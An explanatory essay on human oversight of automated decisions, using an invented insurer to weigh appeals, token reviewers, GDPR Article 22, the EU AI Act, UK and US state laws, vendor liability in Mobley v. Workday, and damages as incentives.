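The customer with the ruined kitchen floor was there when the pipe burst, so she knows something the validators don't. She can use that knowledge only if the insurer explains its decision. If the insurer tells her that the plumber's report describes a slow leak, she can see the mistake at once and ask the plumber for a second letter. If it tells her only that the policy doesn't cover her claim, she may assume the insurer is right.

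Appeals can also reveal a hidden group. Cigna expected customers to appeal 5% of its denials. If all 40 daily errors on handwritten reports are refusals and customers appeal at the same rate, the complaints team will see about ten of these errors in a working week. That is far more than the single error in the random sample, but the appeals help only if the team records what went wrong and tells the people who monitor the system. Neither method reaches customers who give up, and people who struggle with an insurer's forms may give up more often.

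The insurer can afford to offer an appeal for every refusal, whether or not the law requires it. If 5% of the 1,000 people it refuses each day appeal, and a person spends half an hour on each case, the appeals take 25 hours of work a day. That requires just over three people, compared with 111 to review every decision.

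## What does the law require of companies that automate decisions?

Letting customers appeal to a person costs little, but an insurer that bears only a tenth of the harm from a wrong refusal might still prefer not to offer appeals. The law can remove that choice by requiring a minimum level of oversight that managers may not cut to meet a budget or a launch date. How well this protects customers depends on the law's wording, since companies have an incentive to find the cheapest arrangement that complies.

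### "Solely" automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, has applied since 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, describes this as a general ban with exceptions. A company may fully automate such a decision when this is necessary for a contract with the person, when legislation authorises it, or when the person explicitly consents. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

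Europe's data protection authorities said in guidelines finalised in 2018 that a company cannot escape the ban just by having a clerk click "approve". Under the guidelines, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached a similar conclusion in April 2023. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. It argued that employees on a specialist risk team had reviewed the cases, and a lower court had accepted this. The appeal court held that Uber had not shown that this review was much more than symbolic. Uber had not explained what its reviewers were qualified to judge, and nobody had spoken to the drivers. In a companion ruling the same day, the court found that Uber's automated systems for assigning rides and setting fares also significantly affected drivers, so Uber had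 to explain how they worked.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union, whose rulings on EU law are final, considered a different way to avoid Article 22. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay. After a lender turned down an applicant with a poor score, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and the lender had made the decision. If the court had agreed, the applicant would have had nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not officially have made a decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time.

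The ruling matters to companies that buy predictions from outside suppliers. If a supplier rated claims for the insurer, and handlers refused nearly every claim with a bad rating, the supplier could itself be making decisions under Article 22. The court didn't define "strongly", however, so a company that wants to stay outside Article 22 can't tell exactly how much its staff can rely on a prediction before the article applies.

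### What a token reviewer saves

Article 22 treats a decision very differently depending on whether a person took part in it, which gives companies a reason to add a person as cheaply as possible. Suppose the invented insurer sells policies in the EU and refuses 1,000 claims a day. At its usual $4 for five minutes of a handler's time, it has these options:

| Arrangement | Daily cost |
|---|---|
| A handler spends ten seconds approving each refusal | $133 |
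| The system refuses claims openly, and a person spends half an hour on each of the 5% that customers contest | $1,200 |
| A handler spends five minutes on each refusal | $4,000 |

The ten-second arrangement is by far the cheapest of the three, saving the insurer about $390,000 a year compared with a genuine appeals process, but it is the only one that gives customers nothing. It is probably also unlawful after the Uber ruling, though the insurer keeps saving money until somebody proves what the handlers were doing.

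GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but are usually far smaller. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 for not properly explaining its automated refusals of credit card applications. A fine of that size would be less than the insurer saves in two years.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to loosen Article 22, in a package of amendments to the GDPR and other data laws. EDRi (2026), a digital rights campaign group, objected that the proposal moved the article away from being a prohibition with limited exceptions. Under the Commission's text, a company could call full automation necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This would at least weaken the motive for hiring a token reviewer, since more companies could automate openly and offer the appeal instead.

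The change may never become law. An early compromise among the member states appeared to drop it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states agreed their negotiating position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet settled its own. Until the two reach a deal, the original Article 22 applies.

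### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act specifies what the people overseeing "high-risk" AI systems must be able to do, whether or not the decisions are solely automated. Annex III lists the high-risk uses, which include screening job applicants, assessing people's creditworthiness, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance. Household claims are not on the list, so these duties would not apply to the insurer's claims system, though they would apply to any software the insurer used to screen job applicants.

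Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text, mainly concerns the provider, the company that develops the system or puts it on the market under its own name. The provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse any output and stop the system safely. Oversight must match the risk, the context and the system's autonomy. A person doesn't have to approve each decision, and it may be enough for someone to monitor the system and step in when needed. For remote biometric identification, however, such as recognising a face in a crowd, two competent people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

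The company that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has separate duties under Article 26. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep the logs it controls for at least six months, and tell people when a listed system makes or helps to make decisions about them. An employer must inform workers and their representatives before using such a system at work. If the deployer has reason to think the system poses a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use of the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

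This division of duties leaves a gap. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that providers have the duty to make overseers aware of their bias, although design and context also cause it, and that authorities will struggle to enforce this duty. A software maker can put a warning on the claims handler's screen, but it doesn't set her time limit for each file or decide whether she has a target for files closed. Article 26 comes closer to these causes by requiring "support", but it doesn't mention time or targets.

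As of December 2026, neither article binds companies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed both to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. One reason was the lack of technical standards for how to comply. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. The regulation also softened a general duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding, but no longer have to ensure that it is sufficient.

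A high-risk system that is already on the market or in use on the delayed starting date is exempt from the duties until its design changes significantly, unless it is intended for use by public authorities. A recruitment software company therefore has a reason to launch its product in November 2027 instead of January 2028, and to avoid redesigning it afterwards. The rule spares companies from rebuilding systems they bought in good faith, but it also adds another deadline that could reduce the time for testing.

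### When oversight is effective

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explains how a company can tell whether its oversight works. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), gives the most practical answer from an official body. The EDPS supervises EU institutions, not private companies, and the paper does not interpret the law. The paper adopts the same four conditions as the study of exam marking: a means of intervening, enough information, real freedom to override, and "fitting intentions".

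Public bodies have failed on each of these. Poland's employment service used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could formally change the result, but some local managers discouraged or forbade it because they feared scrutiny from above. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff who were supposed to check automated debt notices to welfare claimants sent many out without proper review. Their targets rewarded the number of notices. The staff had the power to object and understood the system well enough to do so, and the EDPS attributes the failure to their intentions, which management had shaped.

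Commercial pressure affects reviewers' intentions in the same way. The EDPS describes a study by the European Commission's research service in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some of them with recommendations from an AI system. They were no more likely to follow a system designed to reduce bias than one that wasn't, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Even if a law requires an employer to give reviewers authority, it can hardly make them want to use it against the employer.

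The paper also recommends outside audits of how far reviewers depend on the system. In Spain, an audit found that police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, a tool that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. But a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of rubber-stamping, and it gets weaker as systems improve. If the insurer's system errs in 1% of cases, a handler who catches half of the errors and never objects needlessly agrees with it 99.5% of the time, while one who approves everything without reading it agrees 100% of the time. An auditor would learn more from logs of which documents each handler opened and for how long.

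Airport security uses a better test, in which software inserts fictional weapons into the X-ray images of real bags at unpredictable moments, then tells the screener whether they spotted them. The insurer could add 20 refusals that it knows are wrong to its handlers' queue each week, and hold back the letters. At $4 a file, ten weeks of this would cost $800 and measure the share of wrong refusals that the handlers catch as a group to within about seven percentage points.

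### Britain, California and Colorado

Other governments have moved away from a general ban on automated decisions and towards rights for the person affected.

| Law | What people must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UK, Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Reconsider a significant automated decision on request | In force since February 2026 |
| California, privacy rules on automated decisions | Nothing if the company gives notice and an opt-out; an appeal to a person can replace some opt-outs | Companies already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 |
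| California, Physicians Make Decisions Act | Decide every denial of care on grounds of medical necessity | In force since January 2025 |
| Colorado, 2026 law on automated decisions | Reconsider an adverse decision on request, where commercially reasonable | Applies from 1 January 2027 |

The UK inherited Article 22 and has now replaced it. A company there may fully automate most significant decisions, though strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. It must tell people about the decision and let them respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. The British act also partly closes the loophole of using a token human reviewer, because a decision counts as solely automated if it had no "meaningful" human involvement. Ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful.

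California's privacy regulator went further and set requirements for the human reviewer. A company is exempt from the rules only if the reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it alongside other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. The ten-second handler would fail at least one of these tests. The rules cover decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare, but not claims on home insurance.

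The state's law on health insurance is the strictest of the four. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional, not software, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity, and only after considering the treating clinician's recommendation, the patient's medical history and their individual circumstances. Signing denials in batches without opening a file, as former Cigna employees described, would very likely violate this rule. But the law sets no minimum time for a review, and it generally doesn't apply to Medicare Advantage or employers that fund their own health plans, because federal law governs both. It therefore doesn't cover much of the business at issue in the Cigna and UnitedHealth cases.

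Commercial pressure can influence the law, as in Colorado. In 2024 the state passed the first broad US state law on high-risk AI, which would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, run risk management programmes and carry out impact assessments. After industry objections, legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions, explaining adverse ones and letting people correct wrong data. It also qualifies human review with the words "commercially reasonable", which lets a company argue that review costs too much, an argument that a legal minimum is supposed to rule out.

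### The vendor and the employer

When a company buys its decision system from a vendor, people harmed by the system may not know whom to blame. *Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in California, tests whether they can sue the vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's recruitment software, and all of them rejected him. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied. He alleges that the software discriminates by race, age and disability.

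Workday replied that it supplies tools and that its customers do the hiring. In July 2024 the judge let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly delegated to it the task of rejecting candidates, a traditional part of hiring. A company that sells spreadsheets would not be liable for a recruiter who used one to sort applicants, because the spreadsheet doesn't reject anyone. In May 2025 the judge allowed applicants over 40 to join together in the age claim. Workday had told the court that employers using its software rejected 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminated.

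US discrimination law holds an employer responsible for whom it hires, even when its software vendor is also liable. Holding both responsible seems sensible, because each can prevent mistakes that the other can't. If a flaw makes the software reject five qualified people at each of 200 employers, no employer is likely to notice, but the vendor could find 1,000 similar cases in its records. Only the employer knows whether the job needs the qualification that the software looks for, and whether its recruiters ever open a rejected application. The AI Act similarly divides responsibility between provider and deployer. A powerful vendor can partly undo such a division by requiring its customers, by contract, to cover its losses.

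### Does mandatory review make decisions worse?

A legal duty to involve a person may add errors if the software is more accurate than the reviewer, as many of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues combined suggest. Johannes Walter, a researcher at the ZEW economic research institute in Germany, complained in the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that too many people see human oversight as a panacea. Green goes further and fears that the promise of review makes bad systems acceptable.

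Most of these laws give people a review if they ask for one, or require somebody able to step in. The objection is to a different requirement. A person who contests a decision usually brings evidence the software never had. When the customer with the ruined kitchen floor sends a second letter from her plumber, the handler can consider evidence that the system didn't, so the system's record on old claims is little guide to which of them will be right.

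California's health insurance law does require a person to make every denial, so the objection is stronger there. But software can still approve care on its own, so a doctor's mistake can't turn an automatic approval into a refusal. It can give a patient treatment they don't need, which costs money and is occasionally dangerous. If software became clearly better than doctors at judging medical necessity, the law would be expensive to keep. Legislators would then need evidence from both sides, including how many denials doctors correct, and insurers have little reason to collect it.

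### Does regulation only produce paperwork?

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that the Omnibus delayed them without fixing this. Companies can also meet demanding requirements with documents that change nothing. According to the IAPP, companies that have to document human oversight under Article 26 often point to an organisational chart and assume that this is enough. But a chart doesn't show that anybody read the evidence in a case, such as a plumber's report.

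Uber lost its case partly because it could not show what its reviewers had contributed. With logs, reasons for overrides and records of who set a time limit, a driver or a regulator can prove that a review was a formality, and a company that expects somebody to read these records has a reason to make sure the review is thorough. Records are worth requiring when they describe what happened to particular decisions, whereas a policy that promises "meaningful human oversight" is easy to write and almost impossible to check.

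It would be better for the law to require results. None of these laws sets a minimum catch rate, the share of errors that human reviewers must catch, although a test like the one at airports could measure it for a few hundred dollars. The EDPS paper describes a proposal by the legal scholar Johann Laux that would have organisations justify using an automated system and publish the results of tests of their oversight. If the law required a certain catch rate, a company could meet it by planting errors that are easy to spot, so an outside auditor would have to choose the test files.

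### Making the company bear the harm

Liability makes a company pay for the harm its errors cause and lets it find the cheapest way to prevent them, rather than prescribing a reviewer. If the insurer had to pay for all the harm from a wrong decision, its break-even error rate would fall from 4% to 0.4%, the same as society's. The extra reviews would then be more profitable than skipping them, so the manager wouldn't need to care more about customers to choose them.

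Most people who suffer a wrong decision never recover anything, so ordinary compensation doesn't achieve this. Let *q* be the share of wronged customers who win compensation and *D* the amount each of them gets. The insurer then bears an average of $200 + *qD* per error. To make it bear the full $2,000, the payment has to be

*D* = $1,800 / *q*

| Wronged customers who win compensation | Payment needed for each |
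|---|---|
| All | $1,800 |
| 50% | $3,600 |
| 20% | $9,000 |
| 5% | $36,000 |

The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell used this reasoning in 1998 to argue that courts should award more than the actual loss when wrongdoers often escape liability. Many courts, especially in Europe, will not. If 5% of customers win and each receives only their own $1,800 loss, the insurer's share rises by $90, to $290 per error. Full review would still lose money, because it pays only when that share is at least $800.

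Raising *q* is often more realistic than raising *D*. Requiring companies to give notice and reasons strengthens liability because it helps customers spot mistakes worth contesting. Collective lawsuits also strengthen liability, since a job applicant with a small and uncertain loss would rarely sue alone.

European liability law is getting stronger for some kinds of harm. Under new EU product liability rules, manufacturers are liable for defects in software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The rules cover injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination, so they would not help someone who was wrongly refused a loan. The European Commission also proposed a directive to make it easier to prove that an AI system caused harm, but withdrew it in 2025.

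Liability can also be set too high. If half of the wrongly refused customers won their cases and the insurer had to pay each winner $36,000, each wrong refusal would cost it about $18,200 on average, roughly nine times the harm. The insurer would then pay many doubtful claims, including fraudulent ones, and recover the money through higher premiums.
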